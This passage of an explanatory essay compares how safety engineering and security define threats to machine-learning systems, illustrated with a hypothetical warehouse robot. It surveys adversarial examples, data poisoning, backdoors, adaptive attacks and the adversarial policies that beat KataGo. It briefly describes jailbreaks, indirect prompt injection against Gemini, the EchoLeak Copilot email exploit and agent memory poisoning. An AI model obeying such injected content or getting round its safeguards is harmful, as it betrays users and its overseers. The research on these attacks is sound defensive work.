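Each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors by itself, and together they caught nearly half. The monitors therefore complement each other, which supports dividing data threats by kind. But the price was high. The model handled about 80% of images correctly, and the combined monitors threw away 31.1 of those 80 points, or 39% of its good detections. (The baseline is slightly uncertain. The model found 78.1% of runways at one runway per image, so at least 21.9% of images should have counted as wrong.)

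In a second experiment, the team altered the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, at three strengths each. The conditions monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. With the strongest noise, the model got 81.6% of images wrong. The monitor of the model's internal numbers caught errors on only 4.7% of images. The image-properties monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, as it did in four more of the 15 tests.

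Rejecting everything may be the right response to a useless picture, but it doesn't reveal a fault. Noise in an image could come from the weather or a failing sensor, and the monitor would receive the same speckles either way. A mechanic needs to know the fault class to decide whether to replace the camera.

Dario and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from faults that are not represented in the input. For example, if a memory cell that stores part of the model flips from 0 to 1, the model can give a wrong answer for a perfect image of a runway. A list of data threats therefore cannot replace a list of faults.

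### A 1% error rate with no defect

Suppose the warehouse classifier misclassifies 1% of images taken in good light with a clean lens. Engineers check the code, the labels and the training settings and find nothing wrong. In the dependability scheme, every failure comes from an error and every error from a fault, so there must be a fault somewhere, but it is not clear where.

Training is the obvious place to look for faults. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) notes that a network can misbehave even when its code has no bugs, because its settings were badly chosen or its training data is unrepresentative. More recently, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) sorted 385 faults in AI agents into 34 types, linked them statistically to symptoms and root causes, and checked the result with 145 developers.

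But some errors would remain even after perfect training. Suppose 2% of the robot's images show a distant grey shape that is equally likely to be a kneeling person or a sack. Whatever the classifier answers, it will be wrong on half of them, which accounts for the 1% (0.02 × 0.5). The engineers could call the choice of a cheap camera a bad decision in development. That explanation works if a better camera was available and the job needed one. If no camera on the market could tell the shapes apart, the only decision left to blame is the company's decision to use a robot at all.

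Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) describe a similar difficulty in *Assurance of System Safety*. In their example, none of a mobile robot's components has failed, but it kills someone because it has no function for stopping early when something moves into its path. They note that the verdict depends on whether a missing feature counts as a fault.

The company could separate some of these cases by training ten copies of the classifier that differ only in their random starting numbers. If all ten miss people in grey coats, the training data probably lack grey coats, and adding some would repair the fault. If each copy misses a different 1% of images, the "fault" in any one copy is just another name for its mistakes, and retraining will only replace them with different ones.

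Several recent works don't look for a defect behind every error. A specification for road vehicles from the international standards body ISO (2024) lists insufficient outputs of AI components separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. According to Jama Software (2025), the specification's definition of AI safety refers to errors caused by "faults and functional insufficiencies", so an insufficiency needn't be a fault. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, and enters a learned sign detector's insufficient performance as a basic event alongside random hardware failures. Engineers can then set an error allowance for the detector without explaining each error.

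*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a detector that missed child pedestrians in certain light and weather. It attributes the failure to a mismatch between the training data, the conditions of use and the safety requirement. The company could change any of the three, so it may be impossible to say which one contains the defect. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) assigns each failure of a predictive model to the earliest stage where something went wrong, but warns that not every failure has a uniquely identifiable cause.

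The 2004 paper partly accounts for this. It distinguishes a single failure from a "dependability failure", which occurs when failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. If the company has agreed to a 1% error rate, each missed picker is still a failure of the classifier, but the classifier is as dependable as agreed. The definition of a fault remains a problem, because it requires a cause for each miss and the engineers know only the error rate.

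They can still act on that rate. Of the four means of achieving dependability that Avižienis and colleagues give, fault removal requires finding the defect, but fault tolerance and fault forecasting do not. If the robot also has a laser scanner that misses one person in 1,000, and its misses are unrelated to the classifier's, both will miss the same person 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 of the time, or once in 100,000. That estimate would be too low if the two sometimes missed people for the same reason, such as a pallet hiding the picker from both sensors.

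## The view that only security problems are threats

Dependability researchers would call the dust on the robot's lens a threat, but many security specialists use the word only when there is an adversary, or attacker. Even among these specialists, definitions of "threat" describe quite different sorts of thing.

### A hazard, an aim or a possible violation

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as a hazard (a source of danger) with intent to exploit a vulnerability. In the earlier example of the dismissed employee's printed jacket, the threat must therefore be the employee, because a jacket can't intend anything.

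*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, covers AI agents that plan and use tools inside companies. It defines a threat as an adversarial goal. By this definition, the threat is the employee's aim to cause a collision.

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) distinguish attackers from threats. An attacker may be an individual, a group or a state. A threat is a potential violation of a security property, such as the integrity of a model's outputs. In their terms, the printed pattern would be an attack technique.

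ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) defines a threat as the potential cause of an incident that may harm a system or organisation. A threat consists of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on that asset. Here the asset is the classifier, the agent is the employee, and the action is showing the classifier a misleading pattern. A vulnerability is a weakness in an asset that one or more threats can exploit. The classifier's sensitivity to small patches of texture would therefore be a weakness but not a vulnerability until somebody was in a position to exploit it.

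The definitions come apart when the situation changes:

| Definition | The threat | If the employee gives up | If retraining makes the pattern useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | The employee, with his intent | Gone | Unclear, since he intends to use a weakness that no longer exists |
| Ghosh and colleagues | His goal | Gone | Still there |
| Bitton and colleagues | The possible corruption of the classifier's output | Still there, since someone else could do it | Gone, for this pattern |
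| ETSI | The employee, the classifier and the act together | Gone | Unclear, since he can still act but can't cause an incident |

A company that counted its threats before and after retraining could thus report progress under one definition and none under another.

ETSI's document also aims to distinguish AI threats from other threats, mainly by the agent behind them. An "AI threat agent" can observe, react and learn, so it can adjust each attack based on the last. ETSI expects this to make attacks more likely without changing the impact of a successful one. When the AI system is the target, the attacker may want the model to do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. The jacket makes the classifier do the wrong thing. Deliberately mislabelled photographs would make it learn the wrong thing, and an attacker who copied the classifier by querying it would make it reveal the wrong thing.

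ETSI doesn't limit threats strictly to attackers, however. In one passage, it calls users' overconfidence a "potential threat", giving the example of people who assume that an AI antivirus program will catch kinds of malware that were missing from its training data. An overconfident user isn't attacking anything, so overconfidence fits ETSI's definition only if trusting a program too much counts as an adverse action.

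### A checksum and a secret key

The best reason to separate attacks from accidents is that they can need different defences. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs from the checksum, he knows noise has altered the message. But Eve, who wants to change the message without Bob noticing, can calculate a new checksum for her altered version. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have.

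The example only partly supports the separation, because the authentication code would also reveal accidental noise. Lin and colleagues assign accidents to safety and attacks to security, but they describe both as threats. Vallée's *Information security and safety for risk management* uses the word more strictly, calling deliberate events threats and random events dangers.

Attacks also make probabilities harder to use. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), engineers can often estimate the probability of accidental failures from past data, but attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point. Suppose the classifier misses anyone whose jacket has a certain pattern, and one jacket in a million has it by chance. This barely changes the average miss rate, but someone who knows the pattern can cause a miss every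 time.

The same difference appears in how people train models. If θ stands for the model's internal numbers, x for an input and L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), then training against accidents means choosing θ to minimise

E[L(θ, x)]

where E is the average over the inputs that the model is likely to meet. Training against altered inputs means minimising

E[max L(θ, x + δ)]

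where the maximum is over every change δ that the attacker is able to make. To know which changes those are, an analyst has to ask what the attacker can reach. Bitton and colleagues list 11 kinds of access, ranging from the whole training pipeline to the ability to alter what a sensor picks up. The employee needs only the sensor access. It would make no sense to ask what access the dust has.

A security failure can also matter before it does any harm. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a language model's safeguards. Critics point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for making a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. A security researcher can accept that and still count the broken safeguard as a failure, because the same weakness could be serious in a more capable model.

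There is still reason for one team to analyse both kinds of problem. Qi and colleagues note that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered inputs, can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Suppose the robots meet people a million times a year and miss one in 10,000, or 100 people. Attackers also show them a pattern 20 times, causing 18 more misses. After adversarial training, the pattern causes only 6 misses, but ordinary misses double to 200. A security team that looked only at attacks would see misses fall by two thirds, although the total had risen from 118 to 206.

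### Protecting people from the robot

Khlaaf separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing agents or conditions in the surroundings from harming the system. She describes these agents and conditions as "often" adversarial, so an aim to do harm is typical of security problems but not required. Her line therefore falls in a different place from the one that Lin and colleagues draw:

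| | Somebody aims to do harm | Nobody aims to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings affect the robot | The printed jacket | Dust on the lens |
| The robot affects its surroundings | A supervisor steers a working robot into a rival | The robot runs into a kneeling picker |

Lin and colleagues would place the left column under security, whereas Khlaaf's definition, taken literally, places the top row there. The accident in aisle 7 involved both directions, since the dust affected the robot and the robot then injured the picker. ETSI's definition does not easily cover the injury, because it mentions harm to a system or organisation and the picker is neither.

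Khlaaf's solution is to start from hazards. Analysts first describe the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, including its application, its users and the routes by which harm could arise. They then ask what could go wrong in those conditions. In one of her examples, the training data for a skin cancer classifier under-represent some groups of people. Using the classifier on a patient who isn't white triggers the hazard, and the effect is a higher chance of missing a cancer. Security specialists trying to protect the classifier from outsiders would have little reason to look for this problem.

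Khlaaf has the same complaint about borrowed security methods. Scoring systems such as DREAD rate the severity and likelihood of individual vulnerabilities, and the scores are subjective. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but AI developers use "red teaming" to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs, which she thinks is closer to stress testing.

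She would keep threat modelling, the security practice of working out who might attack a system and how, but make it one part of a larger safety assessment, because a threat can be a kind of hazard. The printed jacket would then be one of several possible causes of the same hazard, a moving robot that can't detect people.

### Worn motors and grey coats

Khlaaf also objects to some of safety engineers' own methods, including failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Engineers developed such techniques for hardware, which often fails at random. An individual motor may burn out at any time, but tests on many motors give a reliable average failure rate.

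Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and can recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, a bug in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time.

The difference matters most when engineers add spare parts. Suppose a motor has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the robot has two motors that fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. Now suppose the classifier misses one person in 10,000, always someone in a grey coat. If the company installs a second copy and gives it the same images, it misses the same people, so the chance that both copies miss a person is still one in 10,000.

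Inspecting the classifier's design also won't reveal that it has trouble with grey coats, because a machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. And because FMEA focuses on individual parts, engineers who use it alone can miss failures that arise from how the parts work together.

Khlaaf's objection applies most strongly to the calculations. Engineers can still list "misses a person in a grey coat" as a way for the classifier to fail, and work out what the robot would do next, without estimating how often that failure happens. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, include FMEA among the systematic ways to find risks early, and regret that developers of software with machine-learned parts rarely use such methods. Their own proposal uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead, with language models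 doing part of the work and people checking the critical steps.

### Accidents in which every part works

STPA is based on the idea that a system can cause an accident without any of its parts failing. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson attributes such accidents to unsafe interactions between components. In an MIT thesis on the method, Thomas adds that they can happen even when a system operates exactly as its designers intended, for example because the requirements were flawed.

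An Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw is one such case. Thrust reversers redirect an airliner's engine thrust to help it stop, but they would be dangerous in flight, so the A320's software blocked them until it had evidence that the plane had landed. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) lists the conditions the software required, including a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. At Warsaw the wheels slid on a film of water, and the software treated the plane as if it were still in the air. The pilots could not override it. The reversers deployed nine seconds after touchdown, which was too late, and the plane crashed and caught fire.

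The same thing could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the company specifies that the robot must stop when a person is within two metres and stay still until the person has gone. During a fire, the robot is passing through a narrow emergency exit when a crowd of pickers runs towards it. The classifier detects them, the brakes work and the robot stops, which blocks the exit. An analyst who checked each part for failures would find none, because the robot did what the company specified. With STPA, the analyst would start from the hazard, a blocked escape route, and ask when a normally safe command such as "stop" could cause it.

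Khlaaf therefore separates safety requirements from the description of what a system is for. A self-driving car may have to move into the correct lane before a turn, but it could do this perfectly and still cause a collision. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

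This is awkward for the three-part definition of a threat, which requires a fault. Under that definition, if the robot that blocked the exit had no fault, the event was not a threat, even if people died in the fire.

Avižienis and colleagues account for this by saying that a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was supposed to do. The fault would then be the company's decision to write "stop" without an exception for exits. The definition still holds, but the rule looked sensible until there was a fire, and the company could not have found the fault by comparing the robot with its specification. It first had to decide that a blocked exit was unacceptable, which is where hazard analysis begins. The three-part definition is therefore better for describing such an accident afterwards than for anticipating it.

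Hendrycks and Mazeika go further and criticise the search for a single "root cause". They argue that it leaves out feedback loops and indirect influences, such as a weak safety culture or pressure to work faster. In the fire, one such influence might be a manager's decision to cut the evacuation drill to save time. Someone who had to name one fault would probably choose the stopping rule and leave out the drill.

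### An attack that ends in an injury

Using separate vocabularies for safety and security can hide harms that involve both. Qi and colleagues describe how an attacker first damages a security property, such as a model's integrity, and this leads to a safety failure in which the system behaves abnormally and injures somebody. Lin and colleagues want to keep the fields apart, but they also accept that a security breach can cause a safety failure, and give the example of an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and makes it crash.

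The use of "safety" or "security" has affected what people check. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched the technical report for a language model released in 2023, and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. In Chinese and Russian, a single word covers both ideas, which can cause confusion when countries negotiate about one of them. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, had already warned that such ambiguities were a serious problem in protecting critical infrastructure, where many engineering disciplines must work together.

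Security failures lead to harm more directly in AI agents. Ghosh and colleagues match security failures with the harms that follow. For example, an attacker who corrupts an agent's stored memory can lead it to make unsafe decisions based on a false history. Ghosh and colleagues define a threat as an adversarial goal, but they use "safety" for the prevention of both accidental and adversarial harm. They also define a vulnerability more broadly than a threat, as a weakness that either a threat or an error can turn into harm.

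The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same malicious input that gets misleading text from a chatbot can get an agent to run unauthorised code. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email from an attacker might expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, put attacks and accidents in one diagram, called an attack-fault tree. At the top is the event that a drone crashes into a person. Below it are a damaged rotor, with an illustrative probability of 0.7, and loss of control. Loss of control can follow from a miscalculation (0.2) or from lost messages (0.5). If the causes are independent, the probability of a crash is

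1 − (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.88

Messages can get lost because the connection is poor, but also because an attacker floods the drone's control system with traffic. If such an attack has a 0.4 chance of success, the probability of losing messages rises to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7, and the probability of a crash rises to

1 − (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.928

A safety engineer might have stopped the tree at the poor connection, and a security specialist might have stopped it at the successful flood. In the combined tree, both can see that the attack may end with the drone hitting someone, and that a drone that flies home when messages stop would be safer whether or not an attack caused the poor connection.

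The probability of the attack is less reliable than that of the damaged rotor. Pekaric and colleagues take attack probabilities from a public scoring system that estimates how likely people are to exploit a vulnerability within a year of its disclosure. This estimate is a poor guide to how likely an attacker determined to bring down this particular drone is to exploit it. Their trees also include only attacks that can make the system fail, so they would leave out a thief who copied the drone's flight data without disrupting its operation.

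## Does it matter whether anyone intended the event?

In the attack-fault tree for the drone, the least reliable number was the probability of an attack. On one view, this hardly matters to an engineer repairing a system, because the same weakness often leads to both attacks and accidents. If the warehouse classifier gives too much weight to small patches of texture, a picker in a patterned jacket is in danger whether a dismissed employee designed the pattern to fool the robot or a clothing company chose it for its looks. Retraining the classifier would help in both cases. On the opposing view, attackers watch what the company does and change their methods, so a repair that protects well enough against accidents may do little to stop them.

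### Average loss and worst loss

Suppose the company records what people near the robot wear and how often the classifier misses them:

| Clothing | Share of encounters | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Orange vest | 98% | 0.1% |
| Grey coat | 1.99% | 5% |
| Jacket with the pattern | 0.01% | 90% |

For chance encounters, the company needs the average loss. If x is a kind of clothing, P(x) is its share of encounters and L(x) is the miss rate, the average loss is

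Σ P(x) L(x) = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.0199 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0021

or about one miss in 480 encounters. For an attacker, the company needs the worst loss over A, the set of inputs that the attacker can choose:

max L(x) over x in A = 0.9

The shares have dropped out of the second formula, because the rarity of the pattern doesn't stop an attacker from using it.

The repairs rank differently under the two calculations. If the company trained the classifier to handle grey coats as well as it handles orange vests, the average loss would fall by nearly half, to 0.0011, but the worst loss would stay at 0.9. Training it to handle the pattern equally well would cut the worst loss to 0.05 but the average by only about 4%.

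The worst loss depends heavily on what A contains. It is 0.05 if guards keep patterned jackets out of the building, but if the attacker can put tape over the lens, it is 1 however well the company trains the classifier. The company therefore has to do its threat modelling before it calculates the worst loss.

Because training against the worst case can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes making a model correct for most alterations of an input rather than all. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this "probabilistic robustness", measures the probability that a model's answers stay correct under random changes, whereas a test of adversarial robustness looks for a single change that causes an error. If 3 of 10,000 small changes to a photograph make a classifier miss the person in it, the classifier's probabilistic robustness on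 that photograph is 99.97%. That may be enough when the changes come from dust or vibration, but not when an attacker can find one of the three.

### Pranksters who change their method

Suppose the company's warehouses record 100 cases in a year in which pranksters fooled a robot, 90 with patterned jackets and 10 with sheets of cardboard. The company retrains the classifier so that the jackets no longer work, and expects 10 cases next year. But there will be 100 again if all the jacket wearers switch to cardboard, or 55 if half of them switch and the rest give up.

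The same forecast would have worked for natural causes. If 90 misses had come from glare and 10 from dust, putting up blinds would have left about 10, because blocking the sun doesn't produce more dust. The forecast relies on the assumption that

P(x | after the repair) = P(x | before the repair)

This assumes that the repair changes how the classifier responds to each input but not how often each input arrives. The assumption is reasonable for glare, but false when someone notices the repair and reacts to it.

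*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, although the defences' designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues treat a defence's success against an attacker who is unaware of it as only a sanity check. If an adaptive attack does no better than an unaware one, they take this as a warning sign that the tester chose a poor attack.

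Reporting each attack's success rate separately can also understate the risk. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 30 of 100 images and a second fools it on 30 others. Each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 60 images. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring a defence by the best attack on each image.

Language models have the same problem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concerns attacks in which somebody hides instructions in material that Google's Gemini model will read, such as an email. Many academic tests of defences use a fixed set of attacks, and so miss what a well-resourced attacker could do by optimising against the defence itself. More generally, Vassilev and colleagues caution that cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such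 proofs for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack can defeat them.

### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) gave the clearest mathematical support for ignoring intent. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, they argued that adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly corrupted images are signs of the same underlying problem. If so, reducing one should reduce the other.

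The argument starts with a simplified classifier. A computer stores an image as a list of n numbers, so each image is a point in n-dimensional space. In the simplified classifier, a flat boundary separates correct answers from wrong ones. Let d be the distance from a correctly classified image to this boundary.

Now add Gaussian noise of scale s, which means adding to each number an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the image across it. However many dimensions there are, that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The error rate p is therefore the chance that it exceeds d:

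p = Φ(−d/s)

Here Φ(t) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is less than t. Solving for d gives

d = −s Φ⁻¹(p)

For an error rate of 1% and noise of scale 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so d is about 0.23.

The noise is far longer than that. Each of the n numbers adds about s² to its squared length, so its typical length is s√n. Ford and colleagues used small images of 3,072 numbers, so the typical length is about 5.54. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and the length is 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. The nearest error is almost 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. An attacker can reach an error with a much smaller change than random noise because the attacker can aim straight at the wall, whereas nearly all the noise runs parallel to it.

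This is why a classifier can label 99% of noisy copies correctly and still fail on a change too small to see. Suppose engineers cut the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million. Since Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is about −4.75, the formula moves the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.48. Random errors are now 10,000 times rarer, but an attacker needs a change only about twice as large. So even when random errors and attacks come from exactly the same weakness, a repair that nearly eliminates the random errors may do little to prevent attacks.

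Real neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-wall prediction on several of them. For each test image, they found the noise scale that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, noise of scale 0.08 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong answer, it found a different error at only 0.024, so applying the formula to one kind of mistake can badly overstate how safe an image is.

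They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network gets a share p of noisy images wrong, where p is less than half, then at least half of all the noisy images lie within −s Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible for a given error rate. The theorem applies only to the noisy images, not to the clean originals.

Training results partly supported the link. Both adversarial training and training on noisy images made networks more tolerant of noise and increased the distance to the nearest errors. But both made networks less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images. On the most severe contrast test, an ordinary network was about 86% accurate and an adversarially trained one 55%. A network for handwritten digits was another exception, because adversarial training protected it against small attacks without improving its performance in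 noise.

### Later tests on images

Later research suggests that these exceptions were more than curiosities. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured 326 image classifiers and found no statistically significant correlation between robustness to attack and robustness to common corruptions such as compression and changes in contrast. They scored robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, and compared groups of models that differed in their training:

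| Change in training | Robustness to attack | Robustness to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 to 0.52 | 0.66 to 0.62 |
| A long training recipe called A1 | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.50 to 0.06 |
| Self-supervised learning (without labels) before full training | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

All the gains against attack were statistically significant, but the only significant change in the last column was the collapse under A1. Hesse and colleagues suggest that A1 moves the boundary further from the training images but fits the model too closely to the kind of images it trained on. A company that tested only against attacks would have considered A1 a great success.

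*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports that adversarial training usually made a given type of network worse on naturally shifted images. Training on random changes doesn't reliably protect against attackers either. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which such training made models more reliable under random changes but left them with almost no worst-case robustness.

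Ford and colleagues' derivation suggests one reason for the weak link. It concerns noise that pushes an image a little in every direction at once. Fog lightens and flattens the whole picture, which can move the image a long way in a direction where the noise barely moves it. A network can therefore have a boundary close to the image in the direction of fog, even if its boundaries in most other directions are far away.

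Weather-specific training therefore makes sense for a robot that works outdoors. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained traffic sign classifiers using a learned model of how snow and rain change an image. These classifiers outperformed ones given standard adversarial training. Searching for the weather conditions that caused the most trouble and training on those gave the best results, but training on random conditions did nearly as well with less computation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

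That comparison shows that worst-case analysis and intent are separate, though people often confuse them. An engineer can use worst-case analysis on weather even though nobody intends the weather to cause harm. The engineer needs it less there, because nobody selects real snow to match the conditions that the classifier handles worst.

Attacks and natural disturbances can also occur together. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested ten classifiers on natural noise combined with adversarial patches, which are printed designs that mislead a classifier. Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, kept much of the robustness they had against patches alone. Convolutional networks, which build up from small local patterns, did much worse. Testing the warehouse robot against the patterned jacket only with a clean lens could therefore make the robot look safer than it is.

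### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

Institutions that catalogue attacks include only events that someone intended. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, whose current edition Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025, covers attacks on predictive systems and on systems that generate text or images. It leaves out design or implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

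For predictive systems such as the warehouse classifier, they sort attacks by stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. One goal is to disrupt other people's access to the system (an availability breakdown), for example by flooding the classifier with inputs that take unusually long to process. A second is to make the system perform wrongly (an integrity violation), for example by putting the pattern on a jacket. A third is to extract restricted information (a privacy compromise), for example by querying the model to learn whether a certain picker's photograph was in the training data. For generative systems they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on what the system may produce.

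They list six attacker capabilities, including control over training data, control over inputs during use, and the ability to send queries. An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from full ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box"). Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to find out how bad the worst case is.

Knowing an attacker's capabilities helps identify which repairs could work. An evasion attack alters an input to a finished model, and a data poisoning attack inserts or changes training examples. A backdoor attack usually requires both capabilities, because the attacker first trains the model to respond to a hidden pattern and then shows it that pattern during use. Guards at the warehouse door could stop somebody from bringing in the pattern, but not a supplier from tampering with the training photographs.

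The 300 wrongly labelled photographs from the earlier example count as data poisoning if a saboteur changed the labels, but fall outside the taxonomy if a tired employee did it by mistake. The photographs and the resulting classifier could be identical in both cases.

A check on the labels would nevertheless work differently in the two cases. Suppose the company inspects 400 of its 40,000 photographs at random. With 300 wrong labels, the chance of finding at least one is about

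1 − (1 − 300/40,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A saboteur who knows about the check could change only the 20 labels that do the most damage. The chance of finding one of those is about

1 − (1 − 20/40,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The tired employee can't make this adjustment, and has no reason to.

### Altered observations and poisoned rewards

An attacker can interfere with a reinforcement learning agent through its rewards or its observations. Most earlier attacks on such agents altered what the agent observed, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). In the warehouse, an attacker could do this by giving the route software a record that falsely shows an aisle as empty.

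In one example, researchers added two carefully chosen moves to a position in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The moves made KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, play badly when it searched only a little before moving. A deeper search showed that they had barely changed KataGo's real chances of winning. Wang and colleagues object that this attack is unrealistic, because an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move could simply make it resign.

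Data poisoning is also possible and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, applies to every kind of machine learning, including reinforcement learning. The warehouse agent's data come from its practice trips. Someone who altered the recorded rewards to give extra points for cutting corners near people could teach the agent a dangerous policy without changing its code.

### An opponent that loses to amateurs

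Wang and colleagues gave their attacker much less power. It could make only the moves open to any player, placing a stone or passing. It could also run KataGo's neural network on positions of its choice, but could not see the numbers inside the network.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. The researchers instead trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it learn only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started against weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

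The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against this defended version and got a quite different attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Without the bar on passing, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until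 shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

The adversary lost to amateur Go players, but it had learned to exploit one weakness. A human expert who studied its games used the same method to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

KataGo's average performance was superb. Many people had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. An analyst who used past games to estimate the risk would have put it close to zero.

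KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with the earlier bar on passing in the first row:

| Defence | Earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| No early passing | 0% | 95.7% |
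| Ring positions in training | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The 81% in the third row is the adversary's win rate against a KataGo that examined 512 positions per move, and it fell to 4% at 4,096 positions. But another adversary won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 positions. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human could easily have handled. One attack of a new kind got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games.

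Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But Go should be an easy case for a defender because the rules allow only certain moves and the program already plays far better than any human, advantages the warehouse robot lacks.

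### Adaptation without an aim to do harm

The researchers in the Go experiments wanted to expose weaknesses, not do harm, and they gave KataGo's lead developer records of the games to use in training. Under the three-way classification, their adversary would not be an intentional threat. Yet it made KataGo's past record as useless for predicting its results as a saboteur's adversary would have. This happened because the adversary tried many moves against KataGo and kept those that worked, which doesn't require malice.

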